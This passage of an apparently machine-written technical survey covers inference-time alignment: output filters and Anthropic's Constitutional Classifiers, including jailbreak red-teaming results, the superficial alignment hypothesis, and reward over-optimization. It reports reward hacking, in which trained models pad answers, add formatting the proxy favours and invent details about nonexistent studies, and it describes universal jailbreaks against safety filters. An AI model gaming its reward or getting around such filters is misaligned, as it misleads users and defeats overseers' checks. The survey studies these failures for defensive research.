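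TPO avoids the main weakness of self-critique because a separate reward model judges which answer is better. The language model only has to explain that judgment, although its explanation could be wrong. The criticism can also lead the model to answers it would rarely produce from the original prompt, which best-of-N cannot do. However, the amount of computation rises quickly. With five answers per round and two rounds of revision, the model writes 15 answers and four pieces of criticism for a single request. The rounds also have to run one after another, whereas best-of-N can generate all its answers at the same time.

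### Checking an answer before the user sees it

Filtering is the most limited use of a finished answer, since a filter only decides whether to release it. In the simplest version, which Pan and colleagues describe, the model checks its own output for harm. A program can show the model the answer in a new conversation and ask whether it is harmful. This requires no training. The check can leave out the user's message so that instructions hidden there don't affect the result, but it may then miss answers that are harmful only as replies to a particular question.

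The survey also includes ECSO, a method for models that accept images. If the model judges its first answer unsafe, ECSO replaces the image with a written description and has the model answer again, because the model's safety training works better on text. RA-LLM, also in this group, randomly removes parts of a request and tests whether the model still accepts it.

### Constitutional Classifiers

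Anthropic trains separate filters for the most dangerous subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an input classifier checks the user's message and an output classifier checks the model's answer. Both are language models fine-tuned for this task.

The training data start from a constitution, which here means a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed and recipes for mustard gas are not. The permitted categories matter because they teach the classifiers not to block everything related to chemistry. The researchers turn the rules into examples in four steps:

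1. A language model without safety training writes requests covering all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that have slipped in.
3. Programs create variations by translating and paraphrasing the text and by adding known tricks for getting around safety training.
4. A language model invents further attacks, and the researchers add harmless requests from other sources.

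To cover a new danger, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data.

The output classifier works while the answer is still appearing, so users don't have to wait for it to finish. At each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Training gradually changes what counts as the prediction at token t:

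p_t = (1 − ω) · σ(z_t) + ω · max σ(z_s) over all s ≤ t

Here z_t is the classifier's raw score at token t, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. At first, every token's estimate counts separately, which keeps training stable. By the end, only the highest estimate so far counts, which matches how the system works in use. With a threshold of 0.5 and estimates of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the system stops the answer at the second token, so the lower third estimate has no effect.

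### What the first version achieved

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems. The first was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would make the model answer all ten forbidden questions in detail. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of ordinary requests, too many for a usable product.

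The researchers also tested the parts of the prototype on a sample of the participants' prompts. Attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the safety-trained model alone, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier blocked most of the remaining attacks, but the input classifier, which runs before decoding, produced the larger reduction. This weakens the argument for doing all alignment after decoding.

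A later system, designed to block information about chemical weapons, was more practical. In automated tests, it blocked more than 95% of attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. It increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, which was not statistically significant, and increased computation by 23.7%. It was more effective and used less computation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as a filter with only instructions or examples. So a filter can benefit from training even when the model it protects stays unchanged. However, in a week-long public demonstration with 339 participants, participants found one universal jailbreak.

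### A cheaper second version

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, redesigned the system in three stages. They first replaced the separate checks with an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the answer together with the user's message. This helps it recognize harmful answers that look innocent on their own. The change also increased the computation needed for filtering by half, because a larger model now processed every answer.

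To reduce computation, a smaller classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the larger one. The smaller classifier can tolerate false alarms because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which computes a score from activations the protected model already produces. For a 27-billion-parameter model, they estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

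Training the probe raises a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two answers have the same harmless opening and only one becomes harmful. If every token counted equally, training would push the estimate for the shared opening toward 50%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s/τ)

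where z̄_t is the averaged score at position t, the sum runs over all positions, and τ controls how unevenly the weight is spread. Positions with low scores hardly count, so the probe can treat a harmless opening as harmless. A confident false alarm counts heavily, as it should, because in use it could interrupt a good answer.

In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines both scores to make its decision. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

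| System | Cost of filtering | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is the fall in computation. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4. The differences in protection are less certain, because each rate comes from 198,000 to 695,000 attempts that found few vulnerabilities (13, 2, 5 and 1). The tests also differed in the models protected and in some of the questions and rewards offered to attackers.

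Anthropic says refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison mixes two measurements, because 0.38 was the percentage-point increase found in the small 2025 sample. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like reduction is about a third.

The new system, which Anthropic found to be the most efficient filter, is also harder to classify. After-decoding methods are defined by working on a finished answer and needing no access to the model. This filter acts while the model is writing and needs access to its activations, so a company that rents a closed model could not build it.

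### Delay, cost and answers the model never gives

These methods delay the response, except for filters that run while the model is writing. Best-of-N can generate its answers in parallel, but the program can't choose one until the longest is finished. Generating N answers also takes about N times as much computation as generating one, though the prompt has to be processed only once. Developers can avoid this extra computation by training a model to imitate best-of-N, which is a form of fine-tuning.

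Filters use less compute but can only withhold an answer. If the bank's chatbot keeps recommending investments, a filter will keep blocking those answers, and customers will get no help until someone changes the model or its prompt.

A theoretical comparison also favors fine-tuning under some conditions. *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, compares two methods for generating strings of bits: supervised fine-tuning, and training a reward model for best-of-N. Fine-tuning coped better with long answers when the models could represent the target exactly.

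Choosing is also limited to the answers that were sampled, even with a perfect reward model. If the reference model gives a good answer with probability p, at least one of N samples is good with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is one in 1,000, 64 samples include a good answer only 6% of the time, and it takes about 3,000 samples to reach a 95% chance. When p is zero, best-of-N never returns a good answer.

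## Does fine-tuning teach anything the base model lacks?

Best-of-N can return only answers that the reference model sometimes gives, and prompts and steering also rely on what the model learned in pretraining. If fine-tuning merely selects among behaviors the base model already has, a developer can in principle get any of them from a frozen model. But methods that rely on the base model alone will never match fine-tuning if it adds new behaviors.

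The dispute over whether fine-tuning teaches anything new is about which good answers a base model gives within a feasible number of attempts. Without that limit the question is trivial, because the softmax gives every token some probability, so a base model could produce any text if sampled for long enough.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023). It holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats to use with people. In support, they showed that a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 examples followed instructions well. This evidence is indirect, since a thousand examples might still teach a model something new.

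Lin and colleagues, who created URIAL, looked for more direct evidence by comparing Llama-2-7B-chat with its base model:

1. The chat model answered 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding.
2. At each position, the base model read the prompt and the chat model's answer so far, and ranked every possible next token.
3. The researchers recorded where the base model had ranked the token that the chat model chose.

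The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. In an answer about a dog breed, the two models agreed on "Chihuahua" and on its weight and length. The models differed mostly on words that set the tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and on words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and they differed most near the start of an answer. Two other pairs of 7B models gave similar results.

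These figures support the claim about knowledge better than the claim that alignment changes little. The base model never had to start an answer itself, because the chat model had always written the preceding text. Lin and colleagues point out that a base model can answer fluently once given an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The", but choosing the opening is a large part of what an assistant has to get right. If one model begins with "I cannot" and the other with "Sure", the first refuses and the second helps, even if their predictions match on nearly every later token.

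Small differences also compound over a long answer. If a base model gave each token of a chat model's 200-token answer a probability of 0.9, it would produce that exact answer only about seven times in ten billion.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on mathematics, which raised its accuracy on 120 AIME competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens in this way raised accuracy to 18.4%, achieving nine tenths of the gain from training.

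Part of the effect came from style. The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. But using rules to insert "Wait" at certain kinds of places, so that the base model would check its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%. In successful answers to problems that the base model had always failed, three quarters of the inserted tokens were ordinary changes of wording. A low count of changed tokens therefore doesn't show that training changed little, or that a developer could make the same changes without the trained model.

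### Counting the bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the hypothesis precise. They ask how much information someone must add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P on T, given θ, ≥ δ }

Here T is a task, δ is the target score, θ is the model's weights and P is a program that can use those weights. If a very short program can reach the target score, most of what the task requires must already be in the weights. For scale, the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 500 billion bits.

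Nobody can compute the shortest program, so the researchers built programs of three kinds and measured their lengths. Some contain a prompt, some contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them, and some contain a finished LoRA adapter. These lengths exclude standard software libraries. The programs store text compressed with the model's own predictions, so text to which the model already assigns high probability takes few bits.

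On grade-school math problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. The code itself took up most of that length, leaving at most about 1,500 bits for examples or instructions. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4.

These results favor the hypothesis, but they are weaker evidence for training-free methods, because a short program can still update the weights. A little added information may be enough even if prompting is a poor way to add it. Prompts gave the best scores only at the shortest program lengths, where the gains were modest. At medium lengths, training on a selection of examples did better, and the longest programs on the frontier all used adapters.

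Post-training, here meaning all the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, greatly shortened the programs. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best math score and one of 25 million bits to reach its best score on following precise instructions. For the post-trained models, extra length beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes it easy to reach the good performance that pretraining makes possible.

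The comparison has a serious confounder, which the paper acknowledges. The post-training data for both models, Olmo3-7B and SmolLM3, included training material for the math and instruction tests. The best math score also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3, so post-training did more than make the previous best score easier to reach. SmolLM3 also had an intermediate training stage of 3.2 trillion tokens, which may account for some of the difference.

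### Gains that keep growing, and knowledge that goes unused

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Raghavendra and colleagues tested the idea that fine-tuning only reveals abilities the base model already has. If so, a few examples might be expected to reveal all of them. According to Vergara-Browne and colleagues' summary, performance on many tasks levelled off only after a large amount of fine-tuning, so Raghavendra's team judged the hypothesis incomplete.

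Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the amount of information needed depends on the target score. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised Olmo3-32B's math score to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. The last few points may need far more information than the first fifty. This reconciles the two findings, but the researchers admit that they have no principled way to say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for alignment to count as superficial, which makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

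*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) compared what six open base models and their post-trained versions represented internally with what they answered. One task was to judge whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Linear probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did so poorly and often ranked them the wrong way round.

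Post-training made these answers worse on average, lowering d′ by 0.34 in Laubrock's measurements. d′ is the distance, in standard deviations, between a judge's evidence for two classes, and 0 means the judge cannot tell them apart. Post-training improved answers on a second task, judging whether negated statements were true. The probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered poorly until post-training corrected them.

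Laubrock considers the results largely consistent with the hypothesis, because the information about the text was present before post-training. But in the two models with checkpoints from each stage, the weights responsible for the worse authorship judgments were in the early layers, so post-training changed more than the final wording. Adding only 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to the training data improved answers about newspapers and textbooks but reversed those about chat messages.

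Saying that the base model "already knows" something can mean that the model uses the information when it answers, or only that a probe can find it. In the second case, a developer may be able to read the information out without changing the weights, but fitting the probe takes labeled examples, as fine-tuning does.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

The dispute is sharpest in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reward the correct ones. The main measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92% on that problem.

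Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their starting models when given few attempts per problem (small k), but the starting models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math test, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, while pass@256 fell. The trained model was more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it no longer found some of the rare solutions to others.

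A base model could also reach the right number by luck, so the researchers read its reasoning on hard problems. Of 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one valid solution. By contrast, a 7B model distilled from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, by fine-tuning on its written reasoning, beat its base model at every k tested. Whether fine-tuning teaches something new may therefore depend on the source of the training data, since a model has less new to learn from its own attempts than from a better model's.

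If reinforcement learning only makes likely solutions likelier, a sampler might do the same job. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole answer to a power α and rescales. Since

p^α = p · exp((α − 1) · log p),

this is a tilted distribution whose reward is the model's own log-probability, with β = 1/(α − 1). It needs no reward model and no training.

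Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose token A has probability 0.4 and leads to a single answer, while token B has probability 0.6 and leads to two answers with probability 0.3 each. Power sampling with α = 4 produces A 61% of the time, because A leads to the most likely answer. Sampling at the equivalent temperature of 0.25 produces A only 16% of the time, because B is the more likely token.

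The program approximates the power distribution by repeated revision. It drafts a block of 192 tokens, picks a random earlier position and rewrites the text from there. It then keeps the new version x′ instead of the old version x with probability

min{ 1, [p(x′)^α · q(x|x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′|x)] }

where q is the probability of proposing one version from the other. After ten such steps it adds the next block. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with GRPO trained on problems like those in MATH500.

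| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Low temperature alone provided about three quarters of the sampler's gain on MATH500, so much of what looks like an effect of training arises because base models perform poorly under ordinary sampling. Zhao and colleagues found the same with URIAL. Power sampling generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed of the original sampler. A second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026) improves the choice of where to rewrite by favoring positions where the model is uncertain.

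When Zhang and colleagues ran power sampling on Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 only from 71.1% to 73.5%, compared with 84.4% for GRPO. On the harder AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain, and the share of responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12% to 22%. They tested only one configuration, with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so a better sampler might do more. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model solved about 61% of the AIME problems, as many as the trained model, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The base model could therefore produce correct solutions, but favoring probable text did not consistently help it find them.

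### Cases where training went further

If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing from them. This makes it harder for ordinary reinforcement learning to teach a model anything new. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the model then needs some outside structure before rewards can help. Yet several 2026 studies found that training extended what a model could solve in a feasible number of attempts.

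In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) used a toy setting in which they knew all of the pretraining data. In pretraining, their model learned to rewrite strings one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning then trained it to reduce long strings to a single symbol, rewarding only the correct final symbol. The model had too little space to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none at the two hardest levels. After reinforcement learning, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned valid shortcuts that combined several rules into one step. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", it could turn "bae" directly into "a".

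The pretrained model knew every rule it needed, so it probably failed partly because of the space limit. But the shortcuts were absent from its pretraining data, and the researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits.

Training also has an advantage on tasks with many turns. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that agents trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models at every number of attempts tested, provided they had enough turns. Their individual actions were no better, however. In the same situation, the trained model made the better move only 47% of the time in a coding task and 43% in a navigation game, though these figures rose to 67% and 66% after an injected mistake. The base model gave each of the trained model's actions a reasonable probability, but it was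 very unlikely to produce the whole sequence.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the studies conflict because their base models started from different places. What matters is whether the model ever produces a complete solution during training, and whether it can carry out the separate steps. Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings, one that moves the first digit to the end and one that adds 3 to the first digit. The problems required several operations in a row. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

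| Supervised training before GRPO | Combined problems solved before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 0% | 0% |
| Both operations separately | 0% | 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% | 45.2% |
| Both, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% | 98.8% |

A model that knew both operations still had to produce a few complete solutions before reinforcement learning had anything to reward. Gemma-3-1B rose from 0% to 47.6% with no combined examples, but it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once beforehand. On this view, Yue and colleagues mostly studied models that already produced whole solutions, so training made those solutions more common. Qu's models were small and the tasks artificial, and the experiments do not establish that testing the separate steps predicts anything beyond what pass@k already does.

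### What would settle the matter

A decisive test would measure how often a base model produces complete, valid solutions, then compare the best frozen-model method with fine-tuning at the same total computation, fixed in advance. Researchers would need to know the training data well enough to rule out overlap with the test, as Abdulsalam and colleagues could. They would also have to report how the frozen system chooses its final answer. Pass@256 counts a problem as solved if at least one of 256 answers is right, but a user who can't check the answers wouldn't know which one to use. The probability a model gives to good answers, known as coverage, limits what selection can achieve, and selection also needs a reliable way to recognize those answers.

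The answer may well depend on the goal. Style best supports the superficial view, because a tone or format shows from the first few tokens, is common throughout the pretraining text, and needs only a few examples to evoke. Even so, URIAL falls behind well-tuned models in longer conversations.

Refusals also depend on early tokens, and a base model can write a refusal. But pass@k counts a model as successful if any of its k answers is correct, whereas in safety a single bad answer among many can cause harm. A model that refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. A base model's ability to refuse is therefore weak evidence that a prompt will make it refuse nearly every time.

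New skills depend most on the starting model. If the model already solves a problem occasionally, sampling with a good checker can compete with training. If it has the component skills but almost never combines them, the experiments favor training, often starting with some worked solutions. A missing fact is easier to supply than a missing skill, because a developer can put the fact in the prompt.

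## How hard can an imperfect reward be pushed?

Drawing more samples helps only if a program can recognize the good ones, and in alignment the program usually relies on a reward model. Reward-guided decoding, best-of-N and RLHF all raise a reward model's score, which is only a proxy for what people want. Beyond some point the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call reward over-optimization or reward hacking. They disagree about whether methods that don't change the model's weights fail in the same way as training.

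### A rise, then a fall

Tracing this curve with human judges would be very expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized GPT-3 models against each proxy, and tracked the large model's "gold" score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

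best-of-N:  R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning:  R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

α describes the early benefit and β how fast it wears off. Both depend on the method and the proxy. This β is not the KL penalty. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples, and returns to its starting level at d = 4. A best-of-N curve always returns to its starting level at twice the distance of its peak, and a reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

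Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall in true quality to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random scoring errors alone would not produce the fall. If a proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, true quality keeps rising at half the rate of the score.

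Larger proxies and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

Gao and colleagues' results give no reason to think best-of-N is safer than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, both in improving answers and in over-optimizing them, but a model can drift in ways that have nothing to do with the reward. At equal proxy scores, the two methods' curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

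A 2026 follow-up compared best-of-N with the ideal target of RLHF. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They sampled 8,192 answers to each test prompt, then either chose the best of N or reweighted the answers according to the tilted distribution. With both methods, the highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory gives a gain of roughly

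√( min(log M, K) )

where K is the KL divergence, so the safe divergence grows only with log M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons about doubles log M. By this rule, 500 times as much data doubles the divergence a developer can use but raises the gain by only about 40%. The similar curves suggest that best-of-N and the target of RLHF share a weakness. Aouad and colleagues did not train a language model, however, so they could not see what training adds.

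Reward hacking also occurs in reward-guided decoding. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, observed it in inference-time methods and reduced it by capping the reward. A cap limits how far the tilted distribution can move from the reference model.

### What coverage and reward error allow

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method can do when it samples from a frozen model and scores the answers with an imperfect proxy. Their answer depends on two quantities. The first measures coverage, by comparing the reference model with a better distribution π_good that the developer would like to match:

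C = E[ π_good(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],  averaged over answers from π_good

A large C means poor coverage. If a share p of the reference model's answers are good, and π_good is the reference model restricted to those answers, C equals 1/p. The second quantity is the proxy's mean squared error on the reference model's own answers:

ε² = E[ (r_proxy(x,y) − r_true(x,y))² ],  averaged over answers from π_ref

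Regret is the amount by which a method's average true reward falls short of π_good's. For any method, and any C of at least 16 that the reference model allows, there is a case in which

regret ≥ ¼ · √(C · ε²)

Suppose ε² is 0.01. With C = 16, where about 6% of the reference model's answers are good, the bound is ¼ × √0.16 = 0.10. With C = 100, where 1% are good, it is ¼ × √1 = 0.25, a quarter of the range if rewards run from 0 to 1. The bound describes the worst case, and a method may do much better on a particular prompt. But extra samples cannot remove the limit. A developer has to improve the proxy or the reference model's coverage, and fine-tuning is one way to improve coverage.

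The bound is so high because a proxy with a small average error can still be badly wrong about rare answers. Suppose the proxy is exactly right about 99% of answers but gives the other 1%, which are worthless, a top score of 1. Its mean squared error is only 0.01. The chance of drawing at least one worthless answer is 1% with one sample, about 10% with 10, 63% with 100 and over 99% with 500. If no good answer scores as high, best-of-N returns a worthless answer whenever it draws one.

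For rewards between 0 and 1, and once N is large enough for the coverage, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N's regret is at most a constant times

C · log(1/ε) / N + √(N · ε²)

As N grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an overrated one. Even with the ideal N, worst-case regret shrinks only as ε^(2/3), whereas the lower bound shrinks as ε. Best-of-N nearly matches the lower bound when no single answer is much more likely under π_good than under the reference model.

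### Selecting with pessimism

Huang and colleagues' own method, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of samples from the strength of the selection. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability much more heavily. The program works in three steps:

1. It draws N answers, scores them and gives each a weight of max(0, r_proxy − t)/β. It sets the threshold t so that the average weight is 1.
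2. It goes through a set of sampled answers and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
3. It returns the first answer it accepts. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary sample.

In the toy case with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, setting β = 1 gives t = −0.5 and weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The program accepts answer A 20% of the time, B 60% of the time and C always. The final probabilities are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25, compared with 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34 under the tilted distribution. No answer can become more than 2.5 times as likely as before, however many samples the program draws. Best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely, so each increase in N makes a rare, overrated answer more likely.

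On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy with the weak reward model OASST first rose and then fell as N grew, while InferenceTimePessimism's kept rising. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of the small model Phi-3-Mini with up to 8,192 samples per problem.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
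| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the worst reward model, but its 0.9% gain over the reference model there was within the margin of error. It gave no advantage with the two best reward models. The comparison also favored the new method, because the researchers tuned β for it but did not tune N for best-of-N. A better reward model mattered much more than the selection rule.

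The best degree of pessimism may also differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) object that Huang and colleagues overlook how the proxy's scores are distributed. They argue that best-of-N works well when high scores are rare, because picking the top-scoring answer can then find an outstanding one, but that more cautious selection is better when many answers score near the maximum. Their method estimates the shape of the distribution for each prompt and adjusts the selection to it. They report better results than fixed rules for a range of models in mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

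### Finding the turning point

Khalaf and colleagues compare over-optimization to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Suppose all the sampled answers are equally good and the proxy's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score among 4 samples is then about 1.0 too high on average, and the highest among 64 is about 2.3 too high, though the answer is no better.

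They state that as optimization grows, average true reward follows one of four regimes: it rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Each example in the table defines true reward as a function of u, an answer's proxy-score quantile, and shows the average true reward under best-of-N.

| Regime | Example of true reward | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
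| Steady improvement | u | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Reward hacking: improvement, then decline | u − u²⁰ | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| "Reward grokking": decline, then improvement | 1 − u + u²⁰ | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Immediate decline | 1 − u | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

In the second example, the proxy is a good guide for the lowest 85% of its range and misleading above that. Picking the sample with the highest proxy score gives the user a better result than a single sample when there are four to choose from, but a worse result when there are 64.

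The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose true reward is 0 for the lowest 30% of proxy scores, 1 up to the 70th percentile, 0 up to the 95th and 1 above that. Best-of-N then improves up to N = 2, gets worse up to N = 6 and improves again, so it has two turning points. The result holds when true reward has at most one peak or trough along the proxy score. That may often be true, but a developer who has checked only a few values of N can't be sure that the best one is among them.

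Khalaf and colleagues study two versions of best-of-N that favor high proxy scores less strongly. Soft best-of-N draws N answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ · r_proxy). For three sampled answers with scores of 0, 1 and 2, λ = 1 gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. With λ = 0, all answers are equally likely, and as λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. A developer can keep N fixed and lower λ to make the choice depend less on the proxy reward.

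The researchers introduced Best-of-Poisson, which instead uses a random number of samples. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds 1, samples that many answers and returns the one with the highest score. When proxy scores are uniformly distributed, the result is almost the same as the tilted distribution. At the same average proxy reward, the two differ in KL divergence by at most 0.007 nats. A developer can change μ to imitate different strengths of ideal RLHF without training a model for each.

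An algorithm called HedgeTune chooses N, λ or μ. It takes a set of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to quantiles and finds the setting at which average true reward stops changing. For best-of-N, this means solving

E[ r_true(u) · (1/N + log u) ] = 0

where u has the density N · u^(N−1). A solution can be a trough instead of a peak, so a developer should also look at the rest of the curve.

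HedgeTune needs some access to the true reward, which a developer with only a proxy lacks. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once with a stronger judge or a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use, but the judge's errors affect the result. In one experiment, they made the proxy wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 answers. With about 50 samples or more, tuned soft best-of-N got roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. They also trained small proxies on a larger model's preferences, with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning recovered the peak in cases where true reward rose and then fell, but the best setting was to ignore the proxy when it always conflicted with true reward.

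### When the exploit is in the weights

At run time, a developer can choose how strongly to optimize the reward for each request, and can reverse that choice. If the bank's chatbot starts padding its answers because the reward model scores longer answers higher, the bank can lower N the same day, and setting N = 1 restores the reference model. A model trained to pad its answers will keep doing so after the reward model is switched off, and may also do so on prompts unlike those in training.

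Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared best-of-N, with up to 256 samples, and reinforcement learning by optimizing models of 1 to 2 billion parameters against the same proxies. Two larger reward models supplied the gold score. In reinforcement learning, between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing. They attribute this to the KL penalty.

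They also removed formatting, such as lists, from the answers and scored them again. When a Qwen model was trained against a Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for 35% of the unmatched gain. It accounted for none under best-of-N, so training had increased a behavior that the proxy rewarded.

The researchers then asked the trained models questions of a kind rare in training. Some were ordinary factual questions, and others were about studies, laws or companies that don't exist.

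| Model | Proxy used in training | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
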